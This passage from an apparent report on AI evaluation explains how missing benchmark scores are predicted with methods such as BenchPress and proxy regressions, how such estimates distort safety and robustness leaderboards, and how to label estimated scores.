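BenchPress, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos developed at Microsoft Research, does this for their filtered table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which is 23.3% filled. BenchPress first converts percentage scores to logits, and leaves other scores, such as ratings, as they are. It then standardises each benchmark, so that 0 is the benchmark's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The prediction for model m on benchmark b is

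x̂ₘᵦ = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄ᵦ − x̄) + uₘ₁vᵦ₁ + uₘ₂vᵦ₂

The first term, x̄, is the average of all known scores. The next two adjust for how far the model's average and the benchmark's average are from x̄. The last two correct for models that do better on some kinds of benchmark than on others. They use two numbers for each model, uₘ₁ and uₘ₂, which describe the kinds of benchmark it does better on, and two matching numbers for each benchmark, vᵦ₁ and vᵦ₂. Finally, BenchPress reverses the standardisation and the logit.

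As a made-up example, suppose a model averages 0.8 standard deviations above typical, the benchmark adjustment is 0, and the correction is −0.2. The prediction is then 0.6 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. If the benchmark's logits have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the predicted logit is 1.48, which converts to a score of 81%.

BenchPress finds the u and v numbers by minimising the squared error on the known scores plus a penalty, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of all the u and v numbers. The penalty keeps the corrections small where there is little data to support them. BenchPress solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. It averages the results from ten random starting points.

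Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers per model because that gave the lowest error on hidden scores. They also found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. This finding is weaker evidence because those parts are small. One covers 13 benchmarks but only six models, and five factors can fit any six models' scores perfectly once the averages are removed.

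The first factor is general capability, and every benchmark counts toward it in the same direction. The second separates tests of long context and coding from tests of web search and competition mathematics.

### How accurate BenchPress is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points.

| Method | Median error in points |
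|---|---|
| Benchmark average, on the logit scale | 10.0 |
| Separate regressions on correlated benchmarks | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, names hidden | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, names shown | 3.5 |

BenchPress's error is less than half that of predicting the benchmark average. InjecAgent scores could reduce the error for AgentHarm by far less. The separate regressions are about as accurate as BenchPress, but they could predict only 84% of the hidden scores. GPT-5.5 was given the scores of five similar models for each prediction. It probably does better with the names because it learned about the models' reputations in training, and it may have memorised some of the hidden scores.

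Quoting only the median error, 4.6 points, would make a single prediction seem far more accurate than it is. Half of the errors are larger than that, some much larger, and BenchPress's 90% intervals are 27.0 points wide, or about 13.5 points either side of the estimate.

These intervals come from a refined version of the conformal method. A small neural network first predicts how large each error is likely to be, based on how much several prediction methods disagree and how many related results the table contains. Cells with higher predicted errors then get wider intervals. This ranking works fairly well, since the median error was 1.8 points on the fifth of predictions with the lowest predicted errors.

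BenchPress also put pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark 83.8% of the time. This rose to 88.0% for pairs whose true scores differed by at least two points and to 92.1% for those at least five points apart. It did less well at picking out the best models, as its predicted top 10% on a benchmark contained 72.4% of the actual top 10%.

Predicting randomly hidden scores is easier than predicting a new model's scores, because the table already includes other models released around the same time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore tested 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, using only data from models released before each one. They revealed a few of each new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

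The last figure overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. With ten revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zero, and the median is the smallest of the other eleven. That would explain its median error of only 0.5 points. The distortion is much smaller for models with many scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79, and its error was 7.0 points with five revealed and 5.7 with ten.

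The same caution applies to the best-known result, that five benchmarks predict the rest of a model's scores to within 3.93 points. This figure again counts the five measured scores as zero errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn against treating the figure as a forecast for other tables.

The method itself seems to work on other data. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points. On a table built from HELM, Stanford's collection of evaluations, it was 2.9 points. The improvement over 4.6 is less impressive than it looks, because using each benchmark's median score already gave an error of 4.1 points on HELM. BenchPress helped much more on results in the *Every Eval Ever* format, where its error was also 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for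 the benchmark medians.

### What makes a score hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons for large errors. Three reasons related to the benchmark had a clear effect. Scores are harder to predict when models' results on the benchmark are widely spread, when few models have a result, and when no other benchmark correlates strongly with it. To test the last reason, they removed every benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target, and the errors grew.

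Errors are larger for models that have few known scores or don't closely resemble any other model in the table. They are also larger for weaker models, for models without reasoning, and when all the other models in the table are much older.

Removing all benchmarks on the same topic as the target did not noticeably raise the errors, so BenchPress could predict a mathematics score about as well without the other mathematics tests. Removing all other models from the same developer also had no clear effect, though one of the two p-values was 0.011, just above the cutoff of 0.01.

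A separate test shows how the size of the panel affects the interval. For 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied the number of models with a known score and predicted the scores of ten other models.

| Models with a known score | Median error in points | Width of the 80% interval in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23.0 |

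Most of the improvement comes from expanding the panel from five models to ten. A few more direct runs are therefore worthwhile for someone with a panel of five, but going from 15 models to 20 hardly narrows the interval. These figures come from capability benchmarks that correlate strongly with many others, so they may be very different for robustness tests.

### Simpler and newer predictors

Simpler methods may work just as well. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) predicts missing scores using only the benchmarks' averages, spreads and correlations. With one proxy, the predicted standardised score is the correlation times the proxy's standardised score, which is equivalent to the straight line in the AgentHarm example. With several proxies, the method also accounts for the correlations between them, so it doesn't double-count proxies that are nearly identical.

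Smola used 11 tables of public results to test ways of choosing which benchmarks to run. With the method he recommends, matrix completion was not significantly more accurate than this simple predictor. Converting scores to logits didn't help either, though in BenchPress it slightly lowered the median percentage error, from 8.25% to 7.77%. One of the 11 tables is an earlier version of BenchPress's, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Smola says it has too few shared scores to estimate the correlations well, and most collections of safety results are smaller.

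A newer approach trains a neural network to fill in tables in general. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, a network with about 78 million parameters trained on over a million artificial tables. It needs no further training on the table at hand. On four tables of benchmark scores, with 15 benchmarks measured, it beat kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of regression, on two and lost on two. MatrixFormer gives a range of likely values for each empty cell, but Saha and colleagues leave testing those ranges to future work. Until someone tests them, anyone who uses MatrixFormer to make an estimate still needs a conformal interval.

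### Why this accuracy may not carry over to robustness scores

BenchPress's table mostly covers capability benchmarks, and the largest groups test mathematics, coding, and agents using tools. Its only safety benchmark, from a collection of tests called OLMES, is the one with the weakest link to any other benchmark.

For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the single best predictor among the others. The median correlation with that predictor was 0.97, but for the safety benchmark it was 0.62, the lowest of the 132 benchmarks they could compare. By the rule above, a correlation of 0.97 removes 76% of the spread, while 0.62 removes only 22%. The best predictor of the safety score was HumanEval, a coding test with no obvious connection to safety. Because HumanEval was the best of many candidates, and some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, even 0.62 may be an overestimate.

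A regression on HumanEval predicts the safety score with a median error of 5.8 points, close to BenchPress's overall error of 4.6. This doesn't show that safety scores are almost as predictable as other scores, because if most models score within a few points of each other on a benchmark, predicting the average score for every model also gives a small error. To judge the 5.8, we'd need the error of that method on the same safety benchmark. BenchPress itself might also do better or worse than this regression, which uses only one other benchmark.

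Safety scores may also lack the structure that BenchPress relies on. Its first factor is general capability, and the safety benchmark is among the five benchmarks most weakly related to it. In the data from Wang and colleagues, capability correlated only weakly with jailbreak safety. Even the higher of their two correlations, +0.34, would reduce the spread by just 6%. Jailbreak safety also varied widely between developers, whereas BenchPress could predict a model's capability scores almost as well without knowing its developer.

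An estimator could build a similar table from robustness tests alone, but the table would need to be much larger than the panel in the example. With 18 models and only three benchmarks, the averages and two factors can reproduce any set of scores exactly without the penalty, so a perfect fit wouldn't show that the method predicts well. The estimator can test this by hiding known robustness scores one at a time, predicting each one, and checking whether the errors are smaller than those of the plain average.

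Even if an error of 4.6 points carried over, it would be large for the models people most want to compare. About 2% of attacks succeed against a model with a robustness score of 0.98. An estimate 4.6 points too low would put the success rate at 6.6%, more than three times the true rate.

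## What estimated scores do to a ranking

An error in a score matters for a leaderboard when it changes the order of the models. A 5-point error can swap two models that are 1 point apart, but not two that are 20 points apart.

### How often a proxy orders two models correctly

Suppose two randomly chosen models both lack a direct run, and an operator ranks them by their estimates from the same proxy. If proxy and target scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the probability that the order is right is

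1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. "Jointly normal" means that both scores follow bell curves and that the relation between them is a straight line with even scatter.

The formula follows from Sheppard's theorem, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) use to analyze rank correlations in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*. The difference between the two models on the proxy and their difference on the target also have correlation r, and the proxy ranks the models correctly when these differences have the same sign. By the theorem, the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). The chance that both are negative is the same, and adding the two gives the formula.

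Leaderboards with gaps also compare measured scores with estimated ones. For these pairs, the same reasoning applies with √((1 + r²)/2) in place of r, if the measured score has no error.

| Correlation between proxy and target | Two estimated models in the right order | One measured and one estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.72 | 76% | 84% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 90% |

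The operator can get the 75% in the first row without a proxy by giving every untested model the panel average. This usually orders an untested model correctly against a measured model with a high or low score. A high share of correct pairs can therefore be weak evidence that the proxy works. BenchPress's 83.8%, for example, covers every pair with at least one hidden score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half the scores, so filling each gap with the benchmark's middle score would already have ordered about 67% of those pairs correctly.

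The formula also holds for some distributions other than the normal. Converting scores to logits doesn't affect it, because the conversion preserves their order. According to *Testing for Changes in Kendall's Tau* (2012), the underlying identity holds for all elliptical distributions with finite variance, including some with heavier tails than the normal.

It fails when a few models behave quite unlike the rest, which Xu and colleagues treat separately. It also fails when many models tie. In the single-template jailbreak test, 11 of 22 models refused every request. Those 11 form 55 of the 231 possible pairs, so the test, used as a proxy, couldn't order 24% of the pairs.

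The formula also averages over all pairs, including those with scores far enough apart to order easily, while leaderboard readers mostly care about models ranked close together. On a panel like AgentHarm's, where scores have a standard deviation of 0.206, a proxy with a correlation of 0.72 leaves a typical error of about 0.14 in each estimate. Two estimates that differ by 0.05 then have about a 60% chance of being in the right order, compared with 76% for a random pair.

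### A measured model against an estimated one

Model A has a measured score of 0.80, and model B has an estimated score of 0.75. If B's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap is one standard deviation, and B is truly ahead 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.21, as it was for AgentHarm scores predicted from InjecAgent scores, B is truly ahead about 41% of the time. A leaderboard that shows only the scores would list A above B in both cases.

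A's score also has a standard error, which with 100 attacks is √(0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.04. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the gap has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.064, and B's chance of being ahead rises from 16% to 22%. With 1,000 attacks on A, it would be 17%. When B's error is 0.21, A's sampling error makes almost no difference, and the chance stays at about 41%. In that case, more attacks on A would waste money, while a direct run on B would resolve most of the uncertainty about which model is ahead.

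To be 95% sure that A is ahead, the operator needs a gap of 1.645 standard errors. That is about 11 points with the smaller standard error for B and 35 points with the larger one. With the larger one, B's estimate would have to be 0.45 or lower, and a weak proxy rarely produces an estimate that far from the average.

### Estimates bunch around the average

A fitted line pulls its estimates towards the panel average. On average, an estimate is r² times as far from the panel average as the true score is. With a correlation of 0.72, r² is 0.52. The panel averages 0.56, so the best of the 18 models, with a true AgentHarm score of 0.89, would typically get an estimate of about 0.73, which would put it in sixth place.

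InjecAgent is such a weak proxy that the fitted line's estimates for the 18 models bunch between 0.53 and 0.63, while their actual AgentHarm scores run from 0.24 to 0.89. If the top model, Llama-3.1-8B, had no AgentHarm score, the line fitted to the other 17 would give it 0.54 and put it in tenth place. If Mistral-Large, which is joint last, had no score instead, it would get 0.57 and eleventh place.

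Estimated scores are pulled towards the average because this keeps their typical error small. Even when the calculation is correct, measured models therefore fill the top and bottom of a leaderboard that combines measured and estimated scores, whatever the untested models are like. Being untested lowers a good model's rank and raises a bad one's.

An operator could rescale the estimates to be as spread out as real scores. At a correlation of 0.72, this would raise the typical error by about 8% and leave the share of correctly ordered mixed pairs almost unchanged, at 83%. But some models would then reach the top of the table only because the proxy happened to overestimate their robustness.

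### Models from one developer can share an error

In the data from Wang and colleagues, the InjecAgent line overestimates the scores of all three Mistral models by 27 to 31 points and underestimates those of both Amazon models by 17 and 22. A plausible reason is that a developer trains all its models to refuse harmful requests in much the same way, and InjecAgent doesn't measure such refusals. OpenAI's six models don't fit this pattern, with errors ranging from 23 points too low to 22 points too high.

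Shared errors make large changes in a ranking more likely. For example, three untested models might each have an estimated score of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.05, while a rival has a measured score of 0.80 with negligible error. Each of the three then has a 16% chance of being ahead of the rival. The chance that all three are ahead, which would move the rival from first place to fourth, is 0.16³, or about 0.4%, if their errors are independent, but 16% if they share the same error.

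The order among the three models becomes more reliable, though, because an error that they share cancels out of the differences between them.

### Selective publication shifts estimates in one direction

If developers withhold poor results, the reference panel lacks models that did well on the proxy and badly on the target. The fitted line is then too high, and so are the estimates for models whose developers withheld a score.

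A 90% interval for an estimate with a random error of 5 points extends about 8 points to either side. If estimates are also 5 points too high on average, the interval contains the true score only 74% of the time, and if they are 10 points too high, only 36% of the time.

The shift moves estimated models up past measured ones, but if it is the same for every estimated model, their order relative to each other doesn't change. In the pair above, if B's estimate is 5 points too high on average, B's chance of actually being ahead of A is about 2%, not 16%. Widening the interval is a poor correction because it extends the interval equally above and below the estimate. Recalculating the ranking with every estimate lowered by 5 points, and then by 10, is more useful because it shows which places change.

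### Simulating a range of ranks

Pairwise probabilities become unwieldy with more than a few models. A simulation can turn the score errors into a range of ranks for each model.

In an invented example with five models, C, E and G are each tested directly with about 500 attacks, which gives their scores a standard error of about 0.02. D and F have estimated scores with a standard error of 0.10. A proxy with a correlation of 0.87 would leave roughly that much error on the AgentHarm panel, but no one has demonstrated a proxy that strong for a robustness test.

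The simulation draws a score for each model from a normal distribution centred on its listed score, with its standard error as the standard deviation. It ranks the five scores, records each model's place, and repeats this for several thousand rounds. One round might give C 0.81, D 0.86, E 0.69, F 0.57 and G 0.61, which puts D first and F last. The table shows how often models took each place, as a share of all rounds. The 90% range leaves out the best 5% and the worst 5% of a model's places.

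| Model | Score | Standard error | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, measured | 0.80 | 0.02 | 64% | 33% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1–2 |
| D, estimated | 0.75 | 0.10 | 30% | 32% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 1–5 |
| E, measured | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0% | 22% | 56% | 22% | 0% | 2–4 |
| F, estimated | 0.65 | 0.10 | 6% | 13% | 20% | 32% | 30% | 1–5 |
| G, measured | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 33% | 64% | 4–5 |

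D and F could rank anywhere in the table, which also makes the measured models' places uncertain. E could be second, third or fourth, although its score is as precise as C's. If D and F were left out, C, E and G would be in the same order in almost every draw.

These figures assume that the errors of D and F are independent. If the two models come from one developer and share their whole error, each draw should add the same error to both. D then always finishes ahead of F, and D's range narrows to 1–4 and F's to 2–5. But the chance that both are ahead of C rises from about 2% to 7%, and C's range widens to 1–3. First place changes even more if both estimates are 10 points too high, with C first in 92% of draws instead of 64%.

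### When simulated ranges are too narrow

Simulated ranges can be misleading when models are tied. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested a close relative of this method on artificial data, resampling each model's results, ranking the averages, and taking the middle range of the ranks. When no models had equal true scores, the ranges contained the true rank 98% of the time. When some did, coverage fell to 66%. (A tied model has several true ranks, and a range had to contain all of them.)

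Two equally robust models will almost never get exactly the same test score. The simulation starts from the observed scores, so it treats a lead due to chance as a real difference. Robustness leaderboards are prone to this problem because several of the best models often score close to 1.

Neuhof and Benjamini instead compare every pair of models with a significance test, correcting for the number of tests. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. These ranges covered the true ranks 98% of the time with ties and 99.9% without, so they are wider than they need to be. For the five invented models, with the estimates' errors included, the rule gives C a range of 1–3 and G a range of 3–5, and the other three ranges stay the same.

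The ranges also depend on what the operator treats as random. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, a knowledge test that covers 57 subjects. When they treated each answer as a separate observation, the differences between the models were clear. When they instead treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the average scores stayed the same, but the ranges overlapped and three models could each have been fourth.

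In a robustness test, harm categories play a similar role to subjects. A standard error based on 500 attacks describes how much the score would vary with other attacks from the same mix of categories. An operator who wants to know whether the ranking would hold for new kinds of harm should resample whole categories. This will usually give wider ranges, even for measured models.

### How a composite hides the problem

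A composite combines measured and estimated results into one number, so a reader can't see which places in the ranking depend on estimates. Suppose a composite is the plain average of five tests. Model H scored 0.80 on three of them and has estimates of 0.70 for the other two, so its composite is 0.76. It ranks above Model J, which has direct results on all five tests and averages 0.74.

If each of H's two estimates has an error of 0.10 and the errors are independent, H's composite has an error of 0.2 × √2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.028. This is larger than the 0.02 gap between H and J, so there is a 24% chance that J is truly ahead, even if we ignore the sampling error of the measured scores. If the two estimates share their error, the chance is 31%.

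Two fifths of H's composite comes from tests that nobody ran on it. If those scores were estimated from H's three measured results, the composite contains no other information about H and counts those three results twice. J's composite contains five separate results, yet the two models look equally well tested.

Real composites can depend on estimates far more than this. Several of RankedAGI's composites take less than a quarter of their data from actual results. The rule for filling gaps then strongly affects the ranking, as BenchLM's half-and-half fill showed.

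### Ranking remedies and what each loses

**Rank bands** show a range of places instead of a single place. Chatbot Arena already publishes these ranges as "rank spreads". In the votes that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, which covered 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each, OpenAI's o3 ranked second by score with a spread of 2–7, and its o4-mini ranked 17th with a spread of 10–20. Neuhof and Benjamini's pairwise method gave the same range for about half of the models and a wider one for the rest.

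Bands reflect random error, but they often leave the reader without a winner. They also make badly estimated models look better, since a developer can truthfully say that F might be first. An operator can deliberately widen the bands with an indifference margin, which treats models as tied unless the difference clearly exceeds, say, 2 points. This stops tiny differences from deciding places, but it also leaves fewer clear distinctions. Bands don't correct the error when every estimate is too high, with or without the margin.

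**Separate lists** rank only measured models and put the estimated ones in a second table, so estimates can't change a measured model's rank. But they don't show how an estimated model compares with a measured one, even when that would be informative. For example, a model with an estimate of 0.30 and an error of 0.05 is almost certainly less robust than G. A developer that expects a low rank can also keep its model out of the main list by not publishing a result.

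**Down-weighting** gives an estimate less influence than a measured score. It only works in a composite, because a leaderboard with a single test has no other scores to shift the weight to. Even in a composite, it can raise a model's score without any new evidence about the model. If H's two estimates count half as much as its measured scores, its composite rises from 0.76 to 0.775 and its lead over J grows from 2 points to 3.5, because the tests on which H probably does worst now count for less. If robustness is the estimated part of a composite that is otherwise about capability, down-weighting makes the ranking mostly about capability.

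**Head-to-head comparison** uses only tests that both models have taken. Because both face the same attacks, some of the luck in the choice of attacks cancels out. If each model's score has a standard error of 0.02, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.028 when the results are uncorrelated and 0.02 when their correlation is 0.5. When different pairs have taken different tests, Neuhof and Benjamini suggest the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength that best explains its wins and losses.

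Comparing models head-to-head on the tests they share avoids estimated scores, but those tests may not measure what the target benchmark does. In the data from Wang and colleagues, o3-mini scores much better than Llama-3.1-8B on both R-Judge and InjecAgent but worse on AgentHarm. If AgentHarm were the target and its results were missing, a comparison on the other two tests would wrongly place o3-mini well above Llama-3.1-8B.

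On a leaderboard with one robustness test, combining separate lists with rank bands loses the least information. The operator ranks the measured models among themselves and gives each estimated model the range of places it could take if it alone joined them. The measured models C, E and G keep places 1, 2 and 3. D's range would be 1–4 out of four, so its estimate is too rough to place it. If D's error were 0.05 instead of 0.10, its range would be 1–3, with a 65% chance of second place.

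## Deciding whether to publish an estimate, and how to label it

An estimate that could put a model anywhere from first place to last is of little use to readers. Instead of publishing one, an operator should consider running a small part of the target benchmark or leaving the cell empty.

### How many test items an estimate is worth

The formula for sampling error makes it possible to compare an estimate with a short direct run. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ and the model's true score is p, the number of randomly chosen pass-or-fail items with the same error is

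n = p(1 − p)/σ²

AgentHarm scores predicted from InjecAgent had an error spread of 0.21. For a model with the panel's average score of 0.56, testing on about 6 items would give the same sampling error (0.56 × 0.44/0.21² ≈ 6). A proxy with a correlation of 0.72 leaves a spread of about 0.143, equivalent to testing on about 12 items. At a true score of 0.90, the two spreads are equivalent to testing on only about 2 and 4 items.

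Testing a model on a dozen items can be as informative as using a proxy with the highest adjusted correlation that Wang and colleagues found. If a robustness proxy were as accurate as BenchPress is on capability tests, with an error of about 6.8 points, it would take about 53 items to get an equal sampling error for the average model on this panel.

An operator who has both an estimate and a score from running the evaluation can average them, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. If the estimate and a 12-item run each have an error of 0.143, the weighted average has an error of about 0.10. A 100-item run has an error of 0.050 on its own, and adding the estimate lowers it only to 0.047.

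The comparison leaves out access, setup and computation. Testers often want an estimate because they have no access to the model, which rules out a 12-item run as well as a full one. Setup takes nearly as much work for 12 items as for 500, since the tester needs a working harness and judge either way. The amount of computation does fall, roughly in proportion to the number of items.

The formula also assumes that the items are drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Using the first 12 in the file could violate this, because they might all concern the same kind of harm. The formula accounts for chance in which items are drawn and randomness in each answer, but not for changes that affect every answer in a run, such as a provider tightening a filter the day before. Such changes can also affect a run of the full benchmark.

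A short run is least useful for very robust models. A model that resists all 12 attacks could still have a true attack success rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. The operator should therefore publish the result as a partial run, with its own confidence interval.

### Predicting from a few answers

An intermediate option is to query the new model a few times to find out which previously tested models it resembles. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) starts from stored answers that many models gave to the same prompts. The new model answers a few of those prompts, and an embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Two models are close together if their answers to the same prompts have similar numbers. The method uses these distances to place all the models on an eight-dimensional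 map, then predicts the new model's attack success rate from its position among the tested ones.

Helm and colleagues tried this on 79 models and 2,622 prompts. They repeatedly split the models at random into 50 with known success rates and 29 to predict. Their main version takes a weighted average of the map's prediction and the new model's success rate on the few prompts it has answered. That success rate gets 17% of the weight on average with one prompt and 84% with 50.

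The map helps most when there are very few prompts. Compared with using the success rate on the same prompts, the combined prediction lowers the average error by 5.2 points with five prompts, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with 50. Adding a statistical model of prompt difficulty brings the average error with five prompts to 10.8 points. If the errors are roughly normal, about 14 randomly chosen prompts would give the same average error without the map, and fewer would be enough for very safe or very unsafe models. The method therefore saves perhaps nine prompts, which matters only when each one is expensive.

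In the headline result, the method uses 50 prompts, about 98% fewer than a full evaluation, and finds the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would get about 0.25. Most of that reduction is possible because 50 prompts are already enough for a rough result. With that many prompts, the map adds almost nothing to the average accuracy.

Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. This finding is more useful to a tester whose contract forbids attacks, who could perhaps place a model on the map using only harmless prompts. The tester would still need stored answers from a good range of tested models, including recent ones. The 79 models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of the versions tested are no longer available. The experiment also doesn't show how well older models predict newer ones, because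 the splits were random.

The main results use a crude judge, which counts an answer as a successful attack if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. A language-model judge ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, and the map improved predictions by nearly the same amount with either judge.

### When to leave the cell empty

An empty cell is better when the proxy predicts no better than the panel average, as with InjecAgent. A figure of 0.54 would look like information about that model, but the calculation gives almost the same number for any model. If the operator wants to show what tested models typically score, a note above the table can give the average and range.

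Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has a similar rule for failed runs. The company retries a failed question up to 30 times and doesn't publish results that persistent failures have distorted.

If the operator leaves a cell empty, readers may guess the score from the developer's reputation, and that guess could be less accurate than a mediocre estimate. A reasonable minimum for publishing is that the proxy predicts clearly better than the panel average when the operator leaves out each panel model in turn, and that the interval is noticeably narrower than the one without a proxy. How much narrower is a matter of judgment. With a correlation of 0.72 and 18 models, the interval shrinks by about 30%, which is borderline.

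### A cautious value or an unbiased one

Suppose an operator estimates that a hypothetical model K would score 0.65 on AgentHarm, with a 90% interval from 0.38 to 0.92. A proxy with a correlation of 0.72 would give roughly this interval for a model somewhat above the panel average. If a company requires a score of at least 0.60 for deployment, K has a 37% chance of falling short.

If the estimate is too high, the company may deploy an agent that attackers can easily misuse, and the people harmed may never have seen the leaderboard. If it is too low, K's developer loses customers it deserved. Let a be the cost of overstating the score by one point and b the cost of understating it by one point. The expected cost is lowest at the value v for which

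P(true score < v) = b/(a + b)

Raising v slightly adds a to the loss when the true score is below v and subtracts b when it is above. At this value, the two effects cancel on average. If overstating and understating are equally bad, the best value is the median, 0.65. If overstating is four times as bad, the best value is 0.52, and the true score has a 20% chance of being lower. If it is 19 times as bad, the best value is 0.38, the lower end of the 90% interval, and that chance is 5%.

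The case for publishing a cautious value such as 0.52 is that many readers will copy the number and ignore the interval. An underestimate is also easier to correct, because the developer can publish a direct run, while a company relying on an overestimate may not discover the problem until an attack succeeds. A low value also discourages developers from withholding results.

But a single cautious estimate suits few readers, because a bank choosing an agent to handle payments has more to lose from an overestimate than someone choosing a model to help write stories. Understating a score can also lead to an unsafe choice. If the leaderboard lists K at 0.38, a company might instead pick a model with a measured score of 0.50, even though K is probably more robust. And anyone who gives estimates less weight in a composite score may reduce K's influence further without knowing that its estimate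 was already lowered.

The unbiased value with an interval is the better default because the interval includes the cautious values. Readers worried about overestimates can use its lower end, and readers comparing K with other models can use the middle. If a display has room for only one number, the cautious value is easier to defend, provided the operator labels it as cautious. Both choices assume that the panel is a fair sample. If developers may have withheld poor results, even the "unbiased" value is probably too high, and the operator should say so in the label.

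### A complete label and an inadequate one

A label should give readers enough information to judge the estimate and recognise when it is out of date. Here is one for K, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Estimated by the leaderboard operator; no direct run |
| Target benchmark | AgentHarm, scored from 0 to 1, higher is safer |
| Value | 0.65 |
| 90% prediction interval | 0.38 to 0.92 |
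| Model configuration | K 2.1 through the developer's API, high reasoning, no system prompt, no added safeguards |
| Proxy used | Jailbreak test with StrongREJECT requests, score 0.81, same configuration, run by an outside tester in September 2026 |
| Reference panel | 18 models from 8 developers, released in 2024 and 2025 |
| Average error on the panel | 0.12 with the proxy, 0.18 with the panel average |
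| Method | Straight-line fit, version 1.2 |
| Date of estimate | 5 October 2026 |
| Possible bias | Unknown whether the developer has run AgentHarm |
| What would replace it | A direct run on this configuration; withdraw if the developer updates the model |

The label "Robustness: 0.65 (estimated, medium confidence)" would be inadequate. It identifies the number as an estimate, but a reader can't tell which test it refers to, whether "medium" means an error of 5 points or 25, or when the estimate is out of date.

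The configuration is easy to neglect because an estimate involves no test of the model. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with 100 different system prompts of the kind companies use. Between 22% and 80% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the prompt. A proxy result under one system prompt could therefore be a poor guide to the target score under another.

The label includes the panel's release dates to warn readers that the interval may well be too narrow, since K is a 2026 model in this example and every model on the panel is older. With the version number and date, a reader can tell whether a change from 0.65 to 0.58 came from new evidence or a new formula.

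A short run needs its own status, "partial run", and the number of items it used. The same status suits a prediction by the behavioral-geometry method if the method uses prompts from the target benchmark. That prediction also needs a note that the final number depends partly on other models' answers.

### Labels on current leaderboards

RankedAGI calls its predictions for single cells "simulated". They are hidden until a reader switches them on, and then appear in faint or italic type with a green, amber or red dot for confidence. Published results replace them, and RankedAGI never uses one simulated value to calculate another. The wording and typography make it hard to mistake a prediction for a measurement. The dot is less helpful because it shows how much evidence supports the prediction but doesn't give a range for the score.

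BenchLM labels a model's whole score "Estimated" when little evidence supports it. Readers could easily confuse that use of the word with a prediction for a particular missing test, so the label should state exactly what the operator estimated, such as "AgentHarm score predicted from other tests".

Artificial Analysis has shown some of its Intelligence Index scores, especially those of older models, as estimates pending an independent evaluation. A study of algorithmic progress took scores from the company's API, which did not clearly mark the estimates, and the author did not remove them by hand. A critic objected that the early part of the study's trend lines therefore came from a source nobody knew anything about.

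The author agreed that this could be a significant problem but thought the estimated scores looked reasonable. Starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from the company's own runs, gave similar results, so the estimates probably had little effect on this study's findings. With a clear flag in the data, the author could have excluded the estimates directly instead of using release dates as a rough substitute.

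Artificial Analysis still appears to publish estimates. Raschka maintains a gallery of language models with index scores copied from its website. According to the notes for the gallery's 2 November 2026 snapshot, it includes the estimate whenever the original page reports one.

Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API* includes an example response that gives Claude Opus 5.5 an index of 59.1, with no field showing whether the company measured or estimated it. Judging by that example, a user would have trouble telling measured scores from estimated ones. The problem may be limited to the Intelligence Index, because Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* states that the company runs every component of its capability indexes itself.

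### Keeping the label with the number

Artificial Analysis also offers its API to model routers, programs that choose a model for each request based on current scores and prices. Italics and footnotes on a website don't reach a router, so it will treat an estimate of 0.65 exactly like a measurement of 0.65 unless the data also label it as an estimate.

Each further copy of an estimate may omit its label. *AABenchmarkEntry*, a documentation page from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, defines the Artificial Analysis indexes as numbers that can also be empty. Such a field can show that a score is missing, but not whether a score was estimated or measured.

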